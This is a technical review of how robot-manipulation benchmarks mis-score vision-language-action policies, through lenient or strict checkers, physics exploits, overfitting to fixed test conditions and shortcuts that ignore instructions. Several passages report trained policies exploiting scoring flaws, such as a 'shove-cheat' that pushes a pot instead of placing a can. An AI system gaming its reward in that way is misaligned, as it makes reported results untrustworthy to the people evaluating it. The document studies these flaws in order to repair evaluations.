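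The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of 568 proposed situations. Reviewing the pictures and removing duplicates left 61 distinct defects across 49 tasks. Two people examined all 61 and agreed with every one. They also found no defects in a random sample of 50 rejected cases. This is good evidence that the reported defects are real, but the search may have missed others because it tried at most four ideas per task.

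| Benchmark | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

RoboCasa365 is mostly too lenient. For example, one checker counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo is mostly too strict, and rejects a figure 8 that the robot has turned upside down, although it looks the same. RoboTwin is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others, often because its checkers use the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of the fingers. A command above 0.8 counts as open, so a robot that has left a cup standing on its coaster still fails if the command stops at 0.7.

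These counts show which mistakes are possible, but not how often policies exploit them. To measure this, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same rollouts with the original and repaired versions. On all 50 RoboTwin tasks, π0.5's score fell from 46.2% to 42.3%, and the best of the five policies fell from 93.9% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, the VPP policy's score rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 tests used only tasks with known defects, so the changes there would be smaller over the whole benchmark.

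The ranking of the policies did not change on any of the three benchmarks. Chen, Zhou and colleagues did find reversals, but these were on single tasks and between versions of the same policy with similar scores. A checker error seems much more likely to mislead someone claiming a gain of two or three points than someone comparing a policy that scores 46% with one that scores 94%.

### Success at any moment or at the end

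The time at which a checker gives its verdict matters too. Let $f(s_t)$ be 1 if the checker's conditions hold in the simulator's state at time $t$, and 0 if they don't. For a rollout that lasts until time $T$, there are at least three ways to turn these values into a score:

$$Y_{\text{any}} = \max_{t \le T} f(s_t), \qquad Y_{\text{end}} = f(s_T), \qquad Y_{\text{hold}} = \max_{t \le T-h}\ \min_{t \le u \le t+h} f(s_u)$$

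$Y_{\text{any}}$ counts a success if the conditions hold at any moment. $Y_{\text{end}}$ depends only on the final state, and $Y_{\text{hold}}$ requires the conditions to hold continuously for a time $h$.

Most of the benchmarks discussed here use the first rule and stop the rollout as soon as it is met. The rule is also common in robot reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on such training, explicitly counts briefly lifting an object as a success even if the robot then drops it.

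In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the robot stacked three blocks with too much overhang. The stack met the success conditions but began to fall within 60 milliseconds. By then the benchmark had recorded a success and ended the rollout. Their repaired checkers require the conditions to hold for one second. The repairs changed 205 verdicts on RoboTwin, 50 of which were successes that did not last.

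Ending a rollout early can also make it impossible to tell what the policy would have done next. Song and colleagues took ten cases in which RoboTwin recorded success with the object still in the gripper, and let the simulation continue with the gripper commanded to open. In all ten, the object ended up in the right place. However, the recorded rollout looks the same whether the policy would have gone on to release the object, and so got credit slightly too soon, or would have stopped there and got credit for an unfinished task.

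Judging only the final state would catch the falling stack, but it would also fail a policy that puts a bowl in a drawer correctly, keeps moving because it gets no signal to stop, and knocks the bowl out ten seconds later. That is a real failure if the robot is supposed to work unattended, but failing the policy is probably too harsh if the benchmark is meant to measure whether it can put bowls in drawers. Requiring success to last for a second is a reasonable compromise, though the right length depends on the task.

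### When the simulator makes the wrong method work

A policy can also satisfy an accurate checker by using a method that works only in the simulator. In Place Fan, RoboTwin gives the fan a mass of 10 grams, so a robot can lift it by the edge. At a more realistic 600 grams, the fan slips out of the same grasp. With the heavier fan, DP-Cache-Fast's score fell from 61% to 33%, while the original policy's fell from 40% to 38%. Both policies had learned from demonstrations with the light fan, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. But after further training with the heavy fan, the original policy still scored higher, at 53% to DP-Cache-Fast's 45%.

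*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier case from robot navigation. It studied Habitat, a simulator in which an agent has to reach a given point in a building. When an agent hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Agents trained by reinforcement learning used this to cut around corners.

The usual metric, success weighted by path length (SPL), increased the reward for sliding around obstacles. SPL is the average score over all episodes. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the agent took, capped at 1. Habitat measured each movement as a straight line between its start and end, so a slide around an obstacle counted as a shorter path straight through it.

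The researchers scanned a real room and tested nine navigation policies in both the room and its simulated copy. With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.18, and it rose to 0.844 with sliding off. Nine policies is a small sample, and a correlation is bound to be low when almost all the simulated scores are near 100%, but turning sliding off clearly made the simulation a better guide to real performance.

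The paper also says that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously on real robots, which is harder to reconcile with its own results. Among the policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding had an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained without it. This shows that a policy trained in a flawed simulator can still learn something useful, but not that sliding helped, because the amount of noise added to the robot's movements during training also differed.

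AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* listed sliding among its changes since the 2019 competition. It also added noise to the robot's movements and cameras, so we can't tell from the lower scores that followed how much sliding had contributed. A simulator setting still controls sliding, and Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found that it was on by default. Most of the research code they examined turned it off, but some did not. One type of agent succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when they trained and tested it with sliding, and in 31.7% when they trained and tested it without sliding.

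However, the agent trained with sliding still succeeded in 54.6% of episodes when they tested it without sliding. That is well above 31.7%, so cheating doesn't explain the whole gap between the first two scores. Monaci and colleagues suggest that agents trained without sliding get stuck so often that they rarely see the goal and learn less about recognising it.

Faulty physics can also lower a policy's score. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded a RoboTwin rollout in which a policy put a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall, and separated them so violently that the can flew out at 22 metres per second. The checker correctly reported that the can was not in the basket. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of that policy's 44 failures involved this kind of error.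 Replaying the affected rollouts with a limit on how fast the engine separates objects raised the policy's success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%, so some of them would have failed even without the error.

### Why new scenes don't repair the checker

Randomised scoring changes the test conditions but normally applies the same checker to all of them. Drawing more scenes gives a better estimate of $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ in the equation above, but it doesn't remove the two error terms. If the checker's rule is wrong, even a million rollouts would only give a precise estimate of how often the policy satisfies that rule.

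A memorised reach fails if the object is moved far enough, but a policy can exploit many checker errors wherever the objects are. In RoboTwin's Click Bell task, the original checker accepts a gripper that stops just above the bell, because the simulator can report a contact point across a gap of up to 2 centimetres. This happens wherever the bell is on the table. When Song and colleagues required real contact, π0.5's success rate on this task fell to zero and that of another policy, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20%. A third policy, LingBot-VA, kept all of its successes, which shows that the repaired task was possible.

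Reinforcement learning makes errors in the scoring rule more dangerous, because it reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which trains policies this way on RoboTwin, describes a "shove-cheat" in a task where the robot should pick up a can and place it beside a pot. The policy instead pushes the pot towards the can. If the rule tests only whether the two objects end up side by side, the shove passes from a wide range of starting positions, and training on varied scenes could make the policy more reliable at it.

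Randomisation can still change how often an error occurs. A bottle is more likely to roll into the bin by accident if it starts near the edge of the table. But evaluators can't rely on this, because they would need to know about the error to choose scenes that prevent it.

### Stricter checks and what they cost

The most direct fix is to check how the robot did the task as well as the final state. For Put Bottles Dustbin, Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured how long a bottle takes to fall into the bin from various heights near the table's edge, and chose a window of 250 milliseconds. Their checker looks back over that window to see whether the gripper held the bottle above the bin. This excludes a bottle that rolls in, but it would also exclude one that the robot tossed in accurately from the side. Whether such a throw should count depends on what the benchmark's designers want to measure,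 and the instruction should state whether it is allowed.

The choice of threshold can also change which policy scores higher. In RoboTwin's Scan Object task, the robot has to line up a scanner with an object. If the checker allows a sideways error of 25 millimetres, ProbeFlow beats the original policy by 36% to 31%. If it allows 50 millimetres, the original wins by 58% to 50%. The instruction doesn't specify a tolerance, so it would be better to report results over a range of tolerances than to pick one.

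Song and colleagues tested their repaired checkers on the situations that had revealed the defects and on 1,233 scripted expert rollouts, all of which passed. The expert test guards against checks too strict for anyone to pass, but a checker that passes it could still reject other valid methods. The original Place Shoe checker, for example, would pass an expert that always points the toe left. Checkers also need tests on valid solutions that differ from the demonstrations.

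Another approach is to award stage scores, which record how much of the task the robot completed. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a benchmark for long household tasks, reports the average success rate over $K$ stages alongside the success rate for the whole task:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the success rate for stage $k$. Suppose that a policy grasps an object in 90% of rollouts, carries it in 60% and places it correctly in 15%. Its stage score is 55%, although it finishes the task at most 15% of the time. *Mind2Act World* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a partial score from 0 to 100 and the final success rate. A large gap between the two means that the policy often does parts of the task but seldom all of it.

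Scoring each stage can reveal a skipped grasp that a final-state check would miss, but each stage needs its own rule, which can be wrong in the same ways as a final-state rule. Fixed stages can also penalise a robot for doing things in a different order. *Robocasa-Mem* avoids some of this by adapting later checks to what the robot has already done. In one task, the robot may put sugar in either of two cups, and the checker tests whether it then uses the same cup.

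Some alternative scores are defined in a way that decides the result. To account for jerky movements, Chen, Zhou and colleagues ranked their four policies by smoothness in each episode and gave a success 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 points according to rank. On Scan Object, the original policy kept its full 31 points, while ProbeFlow's 36% success rate became 14.4 points, the score it would get if it ranked last in smoothness every time. Jerkiness matters on physical robots, but this score depends on which other policies are in the comparison, so reporting smoothness separately would be clearer.

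Looking at what the robot did remains the best safeguard, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Recording video of every rollout raised the average time per episode in one RoboTwin task from 86 to 160 seconds. Plotting the logged paths against the accepted region avoids most of that extra time, although people still have to inspect the suspicious cases. Song and colleagues' automated search cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task, or about $110 and 43 hours for all 142 tasks. That is modest for a benchmark that hundreds of papers may use, and the maintainers need to repeat the search only when they change a task or its checker.

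## Is a fresh random draw enough, or must the conditions range wider?

A policy with an inflated score on a fixed list of test conditions may have fitted those particular conditions, or it may have fitted the narrow range they came from. Drawing a new list from the same range would easily fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires a wider range.

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before VLAs existed. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) use the term evaluation overfitting for when an algorithm does well in its evaluation but not across the conditions the evaluation represents. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A program with the solution built in beats every program that has to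 learn it. Running fresh trials doesn't reveal this, because the car and the valley are the same in every trial. Whiteson and colleagues propose drawing a new environment for each trial from a stated distribution, as in a helicopter task where the wind changes each time and the program doesn't know it in advance.

Jiang and colleagues draw a similar line for robot benchmarks. Sample overfitting means fitting the particular conditions in the official list, and distribution overfitting means fitting the narrow range behind it. In the notation used earlier, let $D_{\text{list}}$ be the distribution that produced the official list and $D_{\text{wide}}$ a wider one. Then

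$$S_{\text{static}}(\pi) - S_{\text{rand}}(\pi; D_{\text{wide}}) = \big[S_{\text{static}}(\pi) - S_{\text{rand}}(\pi; D_{\text{list}})\big] + \big[S_{\text{rand}}(\pi; D_{\text{list}}) - S_{\text{rand}}(\pi; D_{\text{wide}})\big]$$

A redraw from the same range measures the first bracket, which sample overfitting makes positive. The second bracket can be positive because of distribution overfitting or because the wider range is harder for any policy. This ambiguity complicates most of the results below.

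### Redrawing from the same range

Jiang and colleagues tested for sample overfitting on LIBERO by producing new starting states with the benchmark's own generator. They ran three policies, each for 2,000 rollouts on the official states and 10,000 on the new ones. All three scored between 97% and 98% on the official states. On the new states, Spatial Forcing fell by 0.62 percentage points, SimVLA rose by 0.30 and π0.5 fell by 0.14. The 95% confidence intervals for these changes all include zero, and the largest drop within any of them is about 1.3 points. So there is very little sample overfitting on LIBERO, at least in these three policies.

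We should expect this from LIBERO's small patches, because a task's 50 demonstrations will already include a starting position close to almost any new one.

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training* that some of LIBERO's official states vary even less than the benchmark's task files allow. In LIBERO-Object, the files allow the target to start anywhere in a five-centimetre square, but its stored positions spread over 1.9 centimetres at most. In six of the ten tasks, the target starts at the same point every time. The other three suites use their full regions.

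To measure this kind of concentration without running any policy, Allada and colleagues define a placement radius for an object $o$ in a task $t$:

$$R_t(o) = \min_{c}\ \max_{s}\ \lVert x_t^o(s) - c \rVert$$

Here $x_t^o(s)$ is the object's position on the table in stored state $s$, and $c$ is any fixed point. $R_t(o)$ is the radius of the smallest circle that contains every stored position. If a gripper can miss by up to $R_t(o)$ and still grasp the object, a controller can succeed from every stored state by going to the centre of that circle. The radius ranges from 0 to 1.2 centimetres for the targets in LIBERO-Object and is around 3 centimetres in LIBERO-Long.

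Allada and colleagues tested a hand-written controller on one LIBERO-Object task. The controller receives no images and always goes to the average stored positions of the target and the basket. It succeeded in 25 of 30 rollouts from the official states, but in only 10 of 30 when the target could start anywhere in its permitted square. When given the true positions, the same controller succeeded in all 30 of the new states, so it could make the movements they required.

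The experiment is tiny, and it doesn't show that any trained policy relies on the frozen positions. Jiang and colleagues' redraw suggests that the best ones don't rely on them much. If their new states spread LIBERO-Object's targets over the full squares and scores on the other three suites held steady, the overall change of less than a point means that the LIBERO-Object score fell by a few points at most. Trained policies can use their cameras to correct a reach by a few centimetres, which the blind controller could not do.

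A redraw from the same generator can be a demanding test when the generator is varied enough. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level from each seed. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. CoinRun levels have different obstacles in different places, so an agent that has learned a thousand of them can still fail on the next. In LIBERO, a new draw moves the objects by only a few centimetres, so the same movement usually still works.

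### Widening the range within the training data

CALVIN gives the clearest comparison between a fresh draw and a wider range of conditions because Jiang and colleagues tested the same policies on both. They first drew two new lists of 1,000 five-instruction sequences from the official generator. They then used the official sequences but let the blocks start anywhere in the range used in training, instead of in the official test's fixed poses. The table gives the average number of tasks completed out of five, for policies trained on desks A, B and C and tested on D.

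| Policy | Official test | New sequences | Blocks anywhere in training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New sequences changed the scores by at most 0.11, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to noise. Moving the blocks lowered X-VLA's score by 1.03 tasks, GR-1's by 0.75 and RoboFlamingo's by 0.50, and none of the confidence intervals comes near zero. X-VLA completed all five tasks in 709 of the 1,000 official sequences, but in only 459 with the blocks moved. The drop is smaller for a single task, because these counts require success on all five. If the five tasks were equally hard and independent, the success rate per task would be about 93% before the change and 86% after it.

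Calling this overfitting suggests that the policies adapted to the fixed poses. They can't have learned to expect those poses from the demonstrations, in which the blocks start all over the range. Developers may have kept the designs and checkpoints that did best on the official test, and so selected policies that happen to suit its poses. Or the fixed poses may be easy for any policy, with the blocks well within reach and clear of each other.

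Jiang and colleagues point out that later policies lost more, which fits a field slowly adapting to its test. But the later policies also started with higher scores. As a share of the original score, X-VLA lost 25%, GR-1 23% and RoboFlamingo 21%. Losses this similar suggest an easy set of poses more than growing adaptation, although three policies are too few to settle it. The ranking of the three policies also stays the same. Either way, the official score overstates how well these policies handle blocks across the training range, and drawing new sequences would not have revealed this.

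Desk D does not appear in the training data, so part of the drop with moved blocks could come from trouble finding blocks on an unfamiliar desk. That would be a weakness in generalisation rather than overfitting to the test.

Jiang and colleagues tested policies on SimplerEnv's WidowX task of stacking a green block on a yellow one. They ran each of the 24 official starting states 12 times, for 288 rollouts per policy, and then ran another 288 under each of three changes. The first change swapped the instruction to yellow on green, the second started the blocks on top of support blocks instead of on the table, and the third randomised the block positions and the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates in percent, with an asterisk where the 95% interval for the difference from the official test excludes zero.

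| Test | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | X-VLA | DB-MemVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | 20.8 | 25.3 | 59.7 | 44.8 |
| Reversed instruction | 9.7* | 16.0* | 53.1 | 47.6 |
| Raised blocks | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.3* | 27.4* |
| Random positions and arm pose | 10.8* | 16.0* | 55.6 | 38.9 |

All three changes stay within what the standard training data contain. Of the 53,192 real-robot demonstrations in those data, 41 stack green on yellow and 30 stack yellow on green, so the reversed instruction is about as common as the official one. Both are very rare, though, so a policy could easily have learned neither well.

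The weaker policies lost about a third to a half of their successes when the instruction or the positions changed. The two stronger policies handled those changes but succeeded much less often when the blocks were raised. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may act as if every block sits on the table. Raised blocks might also be harder to stack for some other reason. CogACT-Base did no worse with raised blocks, which is slight evidence against the second explanation, but it succeeds only a fifth of the time and may be succeeding only in the easiest cases.

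Half of the twelve differences could be chance, and the true number may be higher because the intervals treat all 288 rollouts as independent, although the official ones repeat only 24 starting states. The three changes also come from a larger run of seven conditions, so they may not be typical. X-VLA's 28-point drop is too large to dismiss for these reasons. An evaluator who randomised only positions would have seen X-VLA fall from 59.7% to 55.6% and missed the problem with height.

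### How much a fixed reach earns as the range grows

The CALVIN and SimplerEnv tests used policies that others had already trained. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) instead trained new policies at four levels of placement freedom and tested each policy at its own level. So the drops in performance between levels cannot come from testing a policy on a wider range than it trained on.

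The simulated table holds an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and the instruction names the one to grasp. At the first level, each object has its own region of 4 by 6 centimetres, similar to LIBERO's, except that the middle object doesn't move. The regions grow to 8 by 12 and then 12 by 16 centimetres. At the last level, any object can be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres, as long as the objects don't collide.

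An invented policy gives a baseline for these levels. Suppose that it never looks at the table, always reaches for the centre of the named object's usual region, and succeeds if the object is within 3 centimetres of that point. If every position in the region is equally likely, its expected success is the share of the region that lies inside a circle of radius 3 centimetres:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\text{area of the region inside the circle}}{\text{area of the region}}$$

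The whole circle fits inside the 8 by 12 centimetre region, so the blind policy succeeds there $\pi \times 3^2 / (8 \times 12)$, or about 29%, of the time. Its success rate is 15% in the 12 by 16 centimetre region and 1.6% over the whole area, where it reaches for the middle of the table. The smallest region is narrower than the circle, which covers all but the corners, or 22.1 of the 24 square centimetres, so the policy succeeds there 92% of the time.

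The sharp limit of 3 centimetres is a simplification, because a real grasp becomes less reliable with distance instead of failing at a fixed point. When Allada and colleagues shifted their controller's grasping point on one LIBERO task, it succeeded in all 10 rollouts with no shift, 9 at 1 centimetre, 5 at 2 centimetres and none at 4. The region's size would have much the same effect with a gradual limit, because the blind policy's success falls roughly in inverse proportion to the region's area once the region is larger than the gripper's tolerance.

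### What trained policies did at each level

Emukpere and colleagues mainly tested SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, in 100 rollouts per level. They recorded success if the robot was holding the named object at the end, grasp-anything if it grasped any object at any point, and reach if the gripper ended within 5 centimetres of the named object. The table compares SmolVLA's results, in percent, with those of the invented blind policy, whose reach rate comes from the same calculation with a 5-centimetre circle.

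| Placement | Demonstrations | Blind policy, success | SmolVLA, success | SmolVLA, grasp-anything | Blind policy, reach | SmolVLA, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | similar to LIBERO | 92 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 × 12 cm | 500 | 29 | 37 | 48 | 73 | 93 |
| 8 × 12 cm | 1,000 | 29 | 42 | 54 | 73 | 100 |
| 12 × 16 cm | 1,000 | 15 | 41 | 50 | 41 | 100 |
| 12 × 16 cm | 5,000 | 15 | 48 | 55 | 41 | 100 |
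| Anywhere | 10,000 | 1.6 | 2 | 12 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Anywhere | 100,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 |

Emukpere and colleagues report 37% and 41% for the two middle levels in one place and 42% and 48% in another, because the second pair comes from the larger training sets. SmolVLA appears to do slightly better in the 12 by 16 regions than in the 8 by 12 ones, but it was trained on more demonstrations for the larger regions, and a difference of a few points is well within the margin of error for 100 rollouts.

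At the smallest level, SmolVLA's 90% is no better than the blind policy's 92%, so we can't tell from its score in such small regions whether it uses its cameras. At the middle levels it clearly does. In the 12 by 16 regions, it always ended within 5 centimetres of the named object, while the blind policy would get that close only 41% of the time. Real policies combine a rough expectation of where the object is with visual correction, as π0.5 did in Chen and colleagues' tests on LIBERO.

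SmolVLA's success rate still fell by roughly half between the smallest level and the middle ones, mostly because it failed to grasp. In the 12 by 16 regions, it ended near the right object in every rollout but grasped nothing in about half of them. A wider range can therefore lower a score by making a legitimate part of the task, such as grasping, harder, even when the policy goes to the right object.

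When the objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA reached the target in only 4% of trials. A gripper moving to a random point would do about as well, since a circle of radius 5 centimetres covers about 4% of the table. Emukpere and colleagues describe this as a failure to connect the instruction to the right object, and say the policy can still grasp.

Their test with a single object on the table suggests that explanation is incomplete. Even with no other objects to choose from, SmolVLA succeeded only 15% of the time and reached the object 38% of the time. If it grasped this well but picked one of five objects at random, it would succeed 3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from the 2% they measured with five objects. Failing to choose the right object could account for the fall from 15% to 2%. But the larger fall, from 90% to 15%, happens even without a choice, so it must come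 from locating and grasping an object that could be anywhere.

More demonstrations did not help SmolVLA at this level, as the last two rows of the table show. π0.5 improved a little, from 4% to 6% success and from 11% to 16% reach, with the latter at least clearly better than a random point. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that more data alone doesn't solve the problem, but their training settings weaken this conclusion. They list 30,000 training steps with 128 samples each, or 3.8 million samples, while 100,000 demonstrations of 50 time steps contain 5 million, so the policy would not have seen the larger dataset even once in full. They also froze π0.5's image encoder and trained only the part that produces actions, which may have limited how well it could learn to locate objects. The experiment shows that ten times the data is not enough with a fixed amount of training, but leaves open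 whether longer training would help.

### When the range stays small but the pairings change

An evaluator can also stop location from giving away the object without widening the regions. Suppose the five 4 by 6 regions stay the same, but the evaluator shuffles which object goes in which region before each rollout. The blind policy still reaches for the named object's usual region. The right object is there one time in five, and the policy succeeds in 92% of those cases, so its expected success is about 18%. It would still grasp something 92% of the time if the other objects are as easy to pick up.

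Emukpere and colleagues ran a related test with SmolVLA. They trained the policy with each object in three of the five small regions, then tested it with that object in the other two. The policy therefore saw every object and every region in training, but not every combination.

| Object and region | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen together in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
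| Never seen together in training | 0% | 31% | 2% |

On familiar combinations, the policy always ended near the named object, even though the object could be in any of three regions, so it must have used the images to work out which one. On new combinations, it reached the right region only 2% of the time. Picking one of the five regions at random would have been right about 20% of the time, so the lower rate suggests that the policy was choosing among regions where it had seen that object before. It still grasped some object in 31% of rollouts.

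The policy's failure appeared only when the test put a familiar object in a region where the demonstrations had never put it. A fresh draw from the training combinations would have left the policy's reach at 100%. Widening each region by several centimetres might have lowered its success through missed grasps, as at the middle levels, without revealing that it had tied each object to three places.

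## Which changes to the test expose a shortcut, and which leave it hidden?

A change to the test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut leads to the wrong action afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore sort changes by whether the correct action stays the same. Let $a^*(s, \ell)$ be the action that a task requires, given the observation $s$ and the instruction $\ell$. It covers which object to move, where that object is and where it has to go, but not small differences in how the arm gets there. A change from $(s, \ell)$ to $(s', \ell')$ is a nuisance change if

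$$a^*(s', \ell') = a^*(s, \ell)$$

and a counterfactual change if the two differ. Rewording the instruction or recolouring the table is a nuisance change. Swapping the positions of two objects or naming a different object is a counterfactual change.

Suppose that a policy ignores the instruction, so that $\pi(a \mid s, \ell') = \pi(a \mid s, \ell)$ for any two instructions. Rewording the instruction changes neither the required movement nor the policy's movement, so the success rate stays exactly the same however many rewordings the evaluator tries. Now suppose that $\ell'$ names a different object in the same scene, and that no single rollout can satisfy both instructions. If $p(\ell)$ is the policy's success rate under $\ell$, then

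$$p(\ell) + p(\ell') \le 1$$

because the policy behaves the same way in both cases. If it succeeds 97% of the time under the first instruction, it can succeed at most 3% of the time under the second. The same holds for any other input. For example, a policy that never uses the third-person camera passes every test that only moves that camera.

Nuisance changes are good for exposing the opposite fault, where a policy relies on something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the table or the exact words of the instruction. If a policy fails when only the wording changes, its behaviour must depend on the wording.

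### Seven changes to LIBERO

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on LIBERO-Plus, including several versions of OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in percent for five of them. "Wording" means a rewritten instruction, and "layout" means added objects, a moved target, or both.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
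| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Across all ten policies, success fell by an average of 62 percentage points under camera changes and 60 under changes to the arm's starting pose, but only 25 under reworded instructions and 23 under new backgrounds. These drops are probably somewhat inflated, because the published test leaves out variants that most of the models solved.

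Moving the camera changes where the object appears in the image but not the movement the arm has to make, so a policy that has linked image positions directly to movements will reach for the wrong place. A new starting pose for the arm is harder to classify, because the target stays the same but the arm needs a different path to it.

LIBERO-Plus tests new viewpoints by moving only the third-person camera, so the wrist camera works as it did in training. In this test, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 59.7% of rollouts with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The higher score may mostly reflect the policy's ability to fall back on the wrist camera, which is useful for a robot but doesn't show that the policy can handle a new viewpoint.

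The layout column combines a nuisance change (extra objects) with a counterfactual one (moved targets), so Fei and colleagues also tested the two separately. Five policies, including π0 and π0-FAST, coped with the extra objects but not with moved targets. Fei and colleagues take the first result as a sign that these policies had learned to focus on the target. However, a policy that always reaches for the target's usual place would also pass if the extra objects were somewhere else. Only the test with moved targets can distinguish between these explanations.

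Fei and colleagues found the effect of rewording instructions more puzzling, because OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. The model might have understood the new wordings, picked out keywords, or not needed the instruction at all. Besides testing blank instructions, they replaced the goal, for example by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Both items were in the scene, and the success checker was changed to match the new goal. Success fell nearly to zero, with an especially large drop for OpenVLA-OFT, and the arm tended to go for the original object. They conclude that VLAs largely ignore language.

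### When a different action becomes correct

LIBERO-PRO includes both nuisance and counterfactual changes. Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 on it after correcting the evaluation code, which had given policies the wrong instruction in some tests. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 500 rollouts. The first two changes listed are nuisance changes, and the last two are counterfactual.

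| Policy and suite | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| π0.5, Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Spatial | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Object | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
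| GR00T-N1.7, Goal | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Long | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

In every row, both nuisance scores are higher than both counterfactual scores. Rewording barely changes either policy's score, but swapping positions reduces GR00T-N1.7's score to almost zero. On LIBERO-Long, new object appearances also lower π0.5's score by 25 points and GR00T-N1.7's by 34.

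The low scores on new tasks would mean little if the tasks were impossible. To check this on LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that reads the object's name from the instruction and gets its true position from the simulator. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. So the instruction reaches the policy and the arm can do the task, although the program didn't have to find the object in an image.

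These scores don't show what the policies did when they failed. Of π0.5's 381 labelled rollouts, 69% followed a behaviour from training. The next table breaks down some of those rollouts by what changed in the instruction. The last column includes rollouts that nearly met the new requirement, and the remaining rollouts either mixed several tasks or had no coherent movement.

| Change | Rollouts | Did the original task | Did another training task | Followed the change |
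|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Goal: several of these at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 |
| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

### Do these policies ignore language?

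On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 behaved as if it ignored the instruction, doing the original task in all 30 rollouts where the instruction named a new destination. The words did affect it on LIBERO-Goal, where, as noted earlier, it switched to other training tasks. The evidence for these switches doesn't rest on one person's judgement alone, because an automatic comparison of the arm's and objects' paths with the training demonstrations agreed with the human label in 87 of 99 familiar rollouts on LIBERO-Goal.

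Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies use language to select a familiar task and vision to carry it out, but don't combine the two to work out what a new situation requires. A policy like this does well when someone rewords an instruction, because it still selects the right task. It fails when no familiar task fits both the instruction and the scene.

The training data probably explain why the suites differ. All LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy has to use the instruction. In LIBERO-Spatial, every instruction is to move a black bowl to a plate, and only the description of where the bowl starts varies. The policy can therefore learn that suite's demonstrations without using the words for the object or the destination.

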